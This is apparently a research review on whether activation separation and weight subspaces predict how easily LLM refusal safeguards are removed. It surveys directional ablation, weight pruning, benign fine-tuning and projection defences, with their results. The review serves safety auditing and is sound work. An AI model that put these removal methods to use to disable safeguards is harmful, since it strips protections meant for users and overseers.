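The simplest predictors that don't require running an attack measure the distance between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. An auditor chooses a set of each kind of prompt, records activations at some layer and token, finds a direction along which the two sets of activations differ, and scores how well that direction separates the sets. The score depends on the auditor's choices at each step, and a model's activations can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even if the model doesn't refuse the harmful ones.

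### Prompts, token positions and layers

Harmful prompts usually come from test collections such as AdvBench, and harmless ones from ordinary instruction sets such as Alpaca. The two also differ in ways unrelated to harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, notes that AdvBench's requests all end with a full stop, while most of Alpaca's instructions don't. A classifier that used only final punctuation would separate them almost perfectly. An auditor can strip that punctuation and match the sets by length, but other differences remain.

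In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests came from the collections used for fitting. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 on requests from other collections, and 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests looked harmful. The probes had therefore partly learned to recognise the collections.

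The auditor must also choose which token's activations to measure. Chat models receive each request inside a template, a fixed sequence of tokens that marks where the request ends and the answer begins. The model has processed the whole request by the request's last token, and it computes the first word of its answer at the template's last token. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the request's last token reflect the request's harmfulness, while those at the template's last token reflect refusal.

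In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer computed two directions at the same layer, one from the largest activation values across the prompt and the other from the last token alone. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but they lay about 73° apart (a cosine of 0.29), so the direction depends heavily on which activations are used.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful requests and harmless look-alikes separate best at a middle layer and less well in deeper ones. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so to compare layers and models, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides the difference between the two averages by the typical size of the activations at that layer.

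### From two averages to a score

At a given layer, let $\mu_H$ be the average activation on harmful prompts and $\mu_B$ the average on harmless ones. The direction from one to the other, scaled to length 1, is

$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}$$

Projecting an activation $h(x)$ onto $r$ gives a single number, $p(x) = r \cdot h(x)$. Fisher's ratio compares the gap between the two groups' average projections with the spread inside each group:

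$$J = \frac{(\bar{p}_H - \bar{p}_B)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_H) + \mathrm{Var}(p_B)}$$

Cohen's $d$ makes the same comparison without squaring. It divides the gap by the pooled standard deviation $s$ of the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{p}_H - \bar{p}_B}{s}$$

In the toy model from earlier, harmful requests had an average projection of 2 onto the refusal direction, and harmless ones had an average of 1. Suppose four harmful requests have projections of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four harmless ones have projections of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Each group has a variance of 0.5, so Fisher's ratio is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 and $d$ is 1 / √0.5 = 1.41. To find the AUROC, we compare each harmful request with each harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in 11 of the 16 comparisons and ties in four. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 13 / 16 = 0.81.

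The next table shows what happens if the harmful group moves further away while the spread stays the same.

| Gap between averages | Fisher's ratio | Cohen's d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.66 | 1 |
| 7 | 49 | 9.90 | 1 |

The AUROC can't distinguish the last two cases. When it is near its maximum, small differences in AUROC can also hide large differences in how many harmful prompts are caught. Llorente-Saguer tested two ways of fitting a direction on 12 small models, and the average AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the first method caught 80% of harmful prompts and the second 71%.

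Some researchers skip the projection and compare distances in the full activation space:

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}{\sigma_H + \sigma_B}$$

Here $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_B$ are the average distances of the activations from their own group's average, so this version of $F$ depends on the spread in every direction, not only along the line between the two averages. Suppose activations have 4,096 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within its group, and the two averages are 6 apart. A typical activation is then about √4096 = 64 from its group's average, and $F$ is 6 / 128, or 0.047. Yet along the line between the averages, $d$ is 6 and the AUROC is above 0.9999. If the spread in all the other directions grew by a quarter, $F$ would fall by a fifth, but the separation along that line would not change.

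Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *INSEP* that when activations have more dimensions than the sample has prompts, some direction will separate the sample perfectly. An auditor therefore has to fit the direction on some prompts and score it on others.

### One refusal direction or several

A high score does not show that the model uses the direction. Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the refusal direction in 2024, computed candidate directions as differences between average activations. As *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, they chose among the candidates by erasing each one and checking whether the model stopped refusing, rather than by how well it separated the prompts. Adding the direction also made models refuse harmless requests.

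A direction that separates refusal well in a model's activations may not have a strong effect on the model's behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares six ways of finding a refusal direction, in a setting where models may decline questions about events after their training data ends. One probe separated the classes as well as any other method, but its direction had the least effect on refusal.

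Later work found that a single direction does not capture all of refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) identified several directions that can each control refusal, and described the cone formed by their positive combinations. They also found directions that act independently of one another, so removing one may leave the others working. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports a similar redundancy in the weights. Two methods for choosing which parts of a model to edit agreed on only 3% to 6% of their choices, yet both sets of edits made the models refuse.

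The number of directions may still overstate how much refusal behaviour varies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering a model along geometrically distinct directions gave the same refusal rate and mainly changed the style of the refusals.

The number of directions needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can be close to one. When Llorente-Saguer removed the main direction and fitted a new one, the average AUROC across the four instruction-tuned models fell to 0.60, and for two of them it was close to chance. For tamper resistance, the number of directions an attacker would have to remove before the model stops refusing is more relevant. Finding that number requires interventions, and researchers have not agreed on when to stop. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, uses four directions: the difference between the averages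 for refusals and compliant answers, and three that describe how this difference varies between pairs of responses.

### Two scores designed as warnings

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, combined several of these measurements into a Geometric Fragility Score, where a higher value is meant to indicate a more fragile safeguard. The method requires the chat model and the base model it came from. Both process the same 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, matched by length. At each layer, a technique called contrastive principal component analysis finds the direction $v_\ell$ along which the chat model's activations vary most relative to the base model's. The score is

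$$\mathrm{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L} \, |d_\ell| \, \bigl(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d_\ell$ is Cohen's $d$ between harmful and harmless prompts along $v_\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is the difference-of-averages direction at that layer.

The score is higher when harmful and harmless prompts are widely separated, when the separation occurs in late layers, and when it is not closely aligned with the refusal direction. For example, layer 24 of 32, with $d$ = 3 and a cosine of 0.10, contributes 0.75 × 3 × 0.90 = 2.03. With a cosine of 0.33, it contributes 1.51. These cosines are the averages over layers for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B, respectively.

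The cosine term is hard to justify. A model whose prompts separate mainly along the refusal direction seems easy to attack with directional ablation, but the formula gives it a low score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the term itself protects a model against fine-tuning. Their ablation tests also cast doubt on the choice of $v_\ell$. Removing this direction at a single layer clearly reduced refusal in only one of six models, although removing some other direction worked in three more. The separation used in the score may therefore have little to do with refusal in most of these models.

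To test the score, the team fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Fragility score | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.29 | 4 | 80 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.90 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
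| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.67 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.60 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.47 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.47 | 4 | 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.32 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

Five of the models were safe to begin with. Of these, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score and was the only one to end below 100%. The lowest-scoring model would be the one to fall short one time in five by chance. The other four all ended at 100%, so the final result can't show whether the score ranks them correctly.

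Gemma's advantage is also doubtful. It answered every harmful request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, and between 48% and 80% of them in its three runs with 200 examples. It was no more resistant than the Qwen models when judged by the worst case or by the number of examples an attacker needs. The results after five examples fit the score's prediction better, because Tulu, which scored highest, was the only initially safe model to have failed by then. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from a single run and choosing the five-example test after seeing the table means selecting the result that matches the prediction.

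The measurement also depends on the format of the prompts. Lee and colleagues ranked 16 models using raw prompts, and Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B came first, with its harmful and harmless prompts separating most widely in the late layers. When they used the chat template, the model's widest separation was in the first of its 32 layers and was the smallest among eight models. An auditor would have to choose one format before comparing any scores.

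*Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a different warning, a diagnostic that estimates how cleanly an attacker could isolate a model's refusal directions from the activations behind its ordinary answers. It combines an entanglement score (lower means cleaner separation), an AUROC for the candidate direction, and a measure of the remaining refusal signal's strength. A model counts as vulnerable only if it passes fixed thresholds on all three.

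The verdict covers only whether an attacker who has already edited the weights once would gain from editing them again. The table's last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests the model answers, averaged over seven safety tests.

| Model | Entanglement | Verdict | Refusals before editing | After first edit | Effect of further edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.33 | vulnerable | 68% | 20% | +7.8 |
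| OLMoE-7B | 0.41 | resistant | 30% | 9% | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.68 | resistant | 59% | 12% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | resistant | 63% | 28% | −40.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.90 | resistant | 84% | 20% | −5.4 |

The diagnostic correctly predicted that a further edit would be effective on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the other models, the further edit brought little or no gain, and it left Qwen3-8B unable to answer even ordinary test questions. But the first edit had already removed more than half of the refusals from every model, so a developer who took "resistant" to mean safe to publish would have been wrong in all four cases.

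The entanglement score is almost unrelated to the share of refusals lost in the first edit, which was 70% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 76% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 55% for Qwen3-8B. The threshold of 0.36 also lies in a narrow gap between the one vulnerable model and the next model, which scored 0.41. Five models are too few to show that the threshold would classify a sixth correctly.

### Does fine-tuning close the gap?

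If fine-tuning weakened refusal by bringing harmful and harmless activations together, a model with a wide gap between them might keep refusing for longer. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, May 2026) argues that fine-tuning does close this gap in guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before another model receives them. The researchers, a different group from the TamperBench team, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and computed the full-space score $F$ for harmful and harmless prompts before and after.

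| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Only Granite Guardian fits the explanation. WildGuard lost most of its refusals while its score rose slightly, and LlamaGuard refused more often as its score fell. But after fine-tuning, the distance between Granite Guardian's harmful and harmless averages was exactly zero, and none of its answers was recognisable as either a refusal or a harmful reply. This suggests a broken model, or perhaps a failed measurement, more than a model that has lost only its safeguard.

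The behavioural test was also small, with only 20 harmful prompts, so LlamaGuard's change amounts to two prompts. The test used a keyword search to classify answers, but the search could not classify 90% of LlamaGuard's answers even before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model's developer trained it to label requests rather than refuse them.

The scores from before fine-tuning fail as forecasts. LlamaGuard and Granite Guardian started close together, at 0.62 and 0.68, but one's refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points and the other's fell by 85. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues say that geometry predicts safety behaviour, but most of their geometric measurements come from models they had already fine-tuned, when they could test behaviour directly. Their idea that safeguards concentrated in a few directions are brittle could become a forecast, and they recommend measuring concentration before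 fine-tuning. However, their main evidence for this idea is the share of the activation change that fell within the safety subspace, which they could compute only after fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues tested the closing-gap explanation on a much larger scale in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The team fitted probes to the original models at the last token of the request and the last token of the template, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. Reusing the same probes shows whether the information is still in the same place, whereas fitting new ones would show only that it is still present somewhere.

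For each probe they computed retention, the separation between harmful and harmless requests after fine-tuning as a share of the original separation:

$$R = \frac{d'_{\text{tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $d'$ is the gap between the two groups' average probe scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, as in Cohen's $d$. The table shows median retention for the models whose refusals weakened and for those that kept their refusals.

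| Probe | Request, weakened | Request, kept | Template, weakened | Template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Fitted afresh | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, requests from other collections | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for request length instead of harm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the request's last token, harmful and harmless requests remained separable in all 138 versions, including one of Ministral-8B that answered 92% of harmful requests. Separation at this token fell modestly on requests from other collections. At the template's last token, the activations for harmful requests moved towards those for harmless requests, which stayed where they were. With its original threshold, the frozen probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token in the weakened models, compared with at most 3% at the request's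 last token.

Fine-tuning normally causes some change at the template's last token, because it teaches the model new ways to begin its answers. The probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation there. But the harmfulness probe followed refusal much more closely. Across the 138 versions, the separation it retained had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful answers. Fitting a new probe recovered part of the lost separation, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information and partly weakened it.

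Models that have been edited directly to remove refusal also still recognize harm. Llorente-Saguer examined small models from which other people had removed the refusal direction. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts stayed within 0.003 of its value in the intact models, and it was nearly as high in base models that never had safety training. Because this separability barely changes when the safeguard is missing, it can't measure how hard the safeguard is to remove.

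### Why another study found a decline

Tan, Song and colleagues reported in *Q-realign* (January 2026) that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat made harmful and harmless activations less separable in most layers. They measured separability with a full-space ratio similar to $F$, using activations averaged over tokens. Separability fell more when harmful examples made up a larger share of the training data.

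Averaging over tokens explains a little of the disagreement. When Cao and colleagues averaged over the request's tokens, retention fell as harmful compliance rose, but never below 0.90. A larger part may come from the ratio itself, which falls whenever activations spread out in any direction, including directions unrelated to harm. In Cao and colleagues' weakened models, activations at the request's last token moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but separation along the probe did not decrease. Such movement could lower a full-space ratio while leaving harmful requests just as easy to detect.

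Cao and colleagues also trained only on harmless examples, while Tan and colleagues mixed in harmful ones. In their main experiment, fine-tuning on clean data gave a harmful score of about 3%, and making 5% of the data harmful raised it to 40%. Harmful examples may do more damage to the activations, although Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the harmfulness signal at the end of the request.

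Tan and colleagues also report a loss of what they call semantic separability. They measured this by decoding answers from the activations at each layer and counting how many contained a refusal. This is a refusal rate, so its decline shows that the model refuses less but does not show that it has stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests.

Their repair is better evidence that the position of the activations matters. They compressed the tuned models in a way that pushed activations on harmful prompts away from the harmless ones, and the average harmful score fell from 37% to 8%. But the repair could have worked even if the two groups had not merged, because pushing an activation further towards the harmful side could strengthen a refusal that had become too weak to determine the answer.

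### Which separation could support a forecast

The separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, is a poor predictor of tamper resistance because it is close to perfect in nearly every chat model and survives the attacks whose success the auditor wants to predict. The separation at the template's last token is a better candidate because the model's state there reflects its inclination to refuse. At that token, Cao and colleagues' probe also flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, compared with only 1% to 6% at the end of the request.

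Nobody has yet used this second separation to successfully predict how well a model's safeguards resist tampering. Before fine-tuning, the AUROC at the template's last token was 1.000 in all eight of Cao and colleagues' models, but the same LoRA recipe affected them very differently. The tuned versions of Qwen3-32B whose refusals weakened answered 13% to 22% of harmful requests, while those of Llama 3.1 8B answered 34% to 59%. An auditor would need a score with no upper limit, such as $d'$, and would have to show that its value before tampering predicts these differences.

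The original models' probe scores at this position poorly predicted which harmful requests would get through after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.68. Most of the requests that got through had not been borderline cases beforehand. The tuned models' scores did much better, at 0.70 to 0.96, but they are available only after fine-tuning has weakened refusal.

Retention is also hard to compare between models. Versions of Qwen3-32B whose harmful answers rose by 11 to 20 points kept 0.57 to 0.76 of their separation. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept 0.42 to 0.50, although their harmful answers rose by at most 8 points. An auditor could use retention to rank the tuned versions of one model, but could not use a single cutoff for both models.

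Retention may be most useful because it changes early. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of 200 training steps, while harmful answers had risen by 9 of their eventual 22 points. By then, in seven of the eight models, every run that would end with weakened refusals had lower retention than every run that would not. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this to stop a bad run. However, retention can't be used to predict tamper resistance without an attack, because someone has to start the fine-tuning to measure it.

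Whether clean separation between refusal and compliance predicts a weak or a strong safeguard may also depend on the attack. Huang and colleagues' one correct warning suggests that clean separation helps an attacker who edits the weights, but a wide gap might protect the safeguard against fine-tuning. Developers can also train models to show less separation along the refusal direction while they continue to refuse, as Brugere and colleagues do, so a low score need not mean a weak safeguard.

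Even a reliable measurement of the gap would not show how quickly fine-tuning closes it. Two models with equally wide gaps could respond very differently to the same training, depending on how weight changes affect their activations.

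## Testing whether safety occupies its own subspace of the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations by changing its weights, so how refusal depends on the weights should affect how easily an attacker can remove it. If refusal relies on a small region of the weights that the model's other abilities don't use, an attacker can delete that region with little harm to those abilities, and the region's size might serve as a warning. If refusal shares its weights with those abilities, deleting it will damage the model. Researchers have published evidence for both.

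### Extracting a candidate subspace

The usual method requires the aligned model and the base model it came from. For each weight matrix, subtract the base version from the aligned one:

$$\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$$

This alignment update contains everything that post-training changed, including refusal but also instruction following and style. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

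$$\Delta_A = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds to one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The first $k$ output directions are the columns of a matrix $U_k$. They span the candidate safety subspace, and $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ projects onto it. If later fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta_T$, the part of the change inside the subspace is $P_k \Delta_T$. Defences such as Safe LoRA are based on the assumption that a subspace of this kind captures safety.

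The energy-kept ratio is the share of the later update's squared size that lies in the subspace:

$$E_k = \frac{\lVert P_k \Delta_T \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta_T \rVert_F^2}$$

Suppose the alignment update is a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its largest output direction is (1, 0), so projecting a later update onto that direction keeps the first row and sets the second to zero. If the later update has rows (1, 2) and (2, 0), its squared norm (the sum of its squared entries) is 9. The first row contributes 5 of that, so the ratio is 5/9, or about 0.56. A random update would average 0.5, because the subspace covers one of the two output dimensions.

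Mode subspace overlap compares two updates directly. For each one, take enough leading output directions to account for a chosen share of its squared size. If these directions are the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ columns, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has on average a share $k_W/d$ of its squared length in the second subspace. Summing over $k_V$ vectors and dividing by the smaller dimension gives a chance level of $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$. For two subspaces of 64 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.016, so an overlap of 0.25 would be striking. With 1,024 directions each, an overlap of 0.25 is what chance alone would produce on average.

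### Evidence for a distinct region

The best-known evidence that safety has its own region comes from deleting weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They gave every weight two scores, one estimating how much setting it to zero would affect the model's refusals and the other how much it would affect answers to ordinary instructions. They then set to zero the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

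Removing fewer than 3% of the weights made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests that it had originally refused. Its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding was 0.58 before the removal and stayed above 0.5 afterward.

A second version of the experiment removed directions instead of single weights. The team found the output directions most active while the model refused, and removed only the part of them at right angles to the directions most active in ordinary answers. Each edit affected fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix, or about 2.5%. After one edit, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of those with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal. Its measured accuracy was unchanged at 0.58.

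The result for single weights is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would average about 0.375 on the six tests, so the fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 removes almost two fifths of the model's margin over chance. The team also counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as compliant, which would include nonsense from a damaged model. The direction-level edit is more convincing because accuracy held up.

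Sparing the weights used for ordinary answers was essential to preserving accuracy. When the team removed the weights with the highest refusal scores regardless of their other uses, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most important refusal direction lowered it to 0.38, and both figures are close to guessing. The weights that matter most for refusal are therefore also needed for producing sensible text, and the separable region consists of the refusal weights left after excluding these shared ones.

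### Projecting useful and harmful training

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the largest directions of the alignment update, the ones projection defences use, in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 at about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They repeated the tests with subspaces from base models they had trained specifically on safe answers.

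In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the top alignment directions. As controls, they used the same number of directions, either picked at random from the alignment update or taken from a random matrix.

The energy-kept ratio did not distinguish harmful from useful training. It rose in proportion to the number of directions kept, and the top directions held no more energy than random ones. The effect on behaviour, however, did depend on which directions were used. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with random directions drawn from the alignment update. Accuracy is the score on GSM8K, a school maths test, and harmfulness is a judge model's rating from 1 to 5.

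| Directions kept | Maths accuracy, top | Maths accuracy, random | Harmfulness, top | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| All (full update) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.41 | 3.41 |

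Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful training alike, and so reflect where the model is sensitive in general. The results for Llama 2 7B fit this only partly, because the top directions' advantage over random ones was considerably larger for harmful training than for maths. The top half of the directions produced 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for a random half. For the gain in maths, the shares were 60% and 50%.

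The other models show a weaker version of the same pattern. Averaged over all five models, the top half of the directions produced 22 percentage points more of the rise in harmfulness than a random half did, and 14 points more of the gain in maths. In Qwen2.5 7B, the advantage was larger for maths than for harmfulness. The maths shares are imprecise because the paper rounds accuracy to the nearest percentage point, and Qwen2.5 7B gained only seven points. At most, the results suggest that alignment directions are slightly specific to safety, but far from specific enough to filter out harmful training while keeping useful training.

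The second experiment tested such a filter on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Without the filter, training raised Llama 2 7B's maths accuracy by 10 points and its harmfulness score by 1.34. Discarding half of the directions cut the maths gain to 5 or 6 points and the harmfulness increase to 0.35–0.41. The filter suppressed harm more than maths in this model, but choosing directions at random worked as well as using alignment directions, so shrinking the update arbitrarily would apparently have been enough.

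A general loss of ability doesn't explain the results, because projection left general knowledge and the refusal of harmless requests almost unchanged in two Qwen models. When the team projected one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 1.5B, they found no layer where safety and learning separated. The findings also held for a Llama 3.2 1B model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another.

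### Comparing the subspaces themselves

Even if the largest alignment directions aren't specific to safety, some other set of directions might be. In their third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the alignment, harmful and useful updates. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training both alter safety, in opposite ways, so a shared safety subspace should make these two updates overlap more than any other pair.

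In every model, useful and harmful training overlapped the most, but all pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. Training only on safe answers overlapped most with training on maths.

The set-up may explain part of this. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could make them similar regardless of the data. But that doesn't explain why safety training overlapped most with maths.

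A more basic problem is that the overlap averages over many directions, so it can hide a small shared subspace. Suppose two updates each have 500 leading directions in 4,096 dimensions and share exactly five, with the rest random. Their overlap would be about 0.130, compared with 0.122 if they shared none. The difference would be this small even if those five directions controlled refusal. The overlap also ignores sign, so two updates that push a model in opposite directions get the same value as two that push it the same way.

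The fourth experiment compared activations on maths problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths. This is compatible with the near-perfect separation described in the previous section. Overlap measures how far two groups of activations span the same directions, and groups that do can still have averages far enough apart for a probe to distinguish them. The activations also came from the last token the model generated, while the most informative tokens for harmfulness and refusal come before the answer.

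### Do the two results conflict?

The two teams examined different directions, so both can be right. Suppose alignment training changes one weight by 10 and another by 1. The first change makes the model more helpful and more likely to refuse, and the second affects only refusal. The direction of largest change is almost entirely the first weight, so safety and usefulness are mixed in it, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. Wei and colleagues' procedure would skip the first weight, because ordinary answers need it, and select the second. This explanation is consistent with their finding that ordinary answers need the top refusal direction.

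Their deletions show that a small set of weights is necessary for refusal in one fixed model. This does not establish a separate safety module, because other abilities may use the same weights. The researchers could have missed such abilities, since they identified useful weights from one collection of instructions and measured accuracy on six tests.

Fine-tuning can apparently undermine refusal without changing the weights that were necessary for it. Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on 50 harmless examples. The model then complied with 85% of harmful requests, compared with 91% when nothing was frozen.

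Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusal in a given model, as work on directional ablation shows. They dispute that such directions form a subspace that holds only safety and stays the same as training continues. Their experiments cover only linear subspaces. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) suggests one way safety could be separable that their method would miss. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. According to the paper, safety and unrelated concepts are mixed together in the original activations but separate readily in the longer list.

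### Newer evidence

The closest thing to a reply is *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the researchers behind the 2024 study. The team removed weights that help a model produce harmful answers, rather than weights that help it refuse. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that disable refusal. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

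The most useful control was an attempt to remove factual knowledge by the same method. Accuracy on factual questions and the ability to produce harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to each other. The method therefore doesn't make every ability look separable, so its success with harmful answers reflects something about the models.

However, the separation was incomplete. The edited models became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers, although some of these answers had the right form but little usable content.

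Separability also varied with training, which it must do to predict tamper resistance. Harmful answers were easier to remove selectively from aligned models than from their base versions. In a series of OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, the separation depended on refusal until preference training began, after which it persisted even with refusal disabled. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation once refusal was disabled.

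A small overlap between two sets of weights can be misleading when one set is much larger than the other. In the same paper, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, one of which removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. They report an overlap of 0.02% between the two sets. If this is the Jaccard index, which they use elsewhere in the paper, it is the number of shared weights divided by the number that appear in at least one set. With sets this unequal, the index can't exceed 0.04%, so 0.02% would mean that the larger set contained about half of the smaller one, and the low figure would not by itself show that refusal has no unique location.

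In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) support the idea of a concentrated safety signal, arguing that safety occupies a small subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general abilities. They identify this subspace from activations on refused requests, much as Wei and colleagues did, rather than from the largest directions of the alignment update. When they used it to repair a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at classifying news stayed at 0.85, while an older method that added back an unprojected safety update lowered it to 0.69. Their subspace evidently leaves out some changes that harm other abilities.

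Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that the gradient from a safety example lies in a few directions, nearly opposite to the gradients from harmful examples. Training on one safety example cut the share of harmful requests that a tampered Llama 3.1 8B answered from 95.5% to zero. The nearly opposite gradients are compatible with the low overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues measured between alignment and harmful updates, because a gradient gives the best next step from one point, and the best direction can change over the many steps that make up an update.

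### What an auditor could use

Wei and colleagues propose the sparsity of the safety-critical region as a measure of how brittle a model's safeguards are. But they found the region by deleting many candidate sets of weights and checking whether the model still refused, so measuring sparsity this way amounts to running the attack. Sparsity might predict how much other damage an edit does, though an auditor who has already made the edit can measure that damage directly. The study also covered only two models from one family, so it could not show that models with sparser regions are easier to tamper with.

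An auditor could measure the overlap between the top refusal weights and the top utility weights without deleting weights or otherwise attacking the model, because the two importance scores require only the model and two sets of prompts with answers. Wei and colleagues calculated this overlap for each layer of Llama 2 and found less in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They did not test whether the overlap predicts tamper resistance across models.

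Like retention, the energy-kept ratio can't serve as a forecast before release, because someone has to fine-tune the model to obtain the update. It would also help little during fine-tuning, since harmful and useful updates had about the same ratio.

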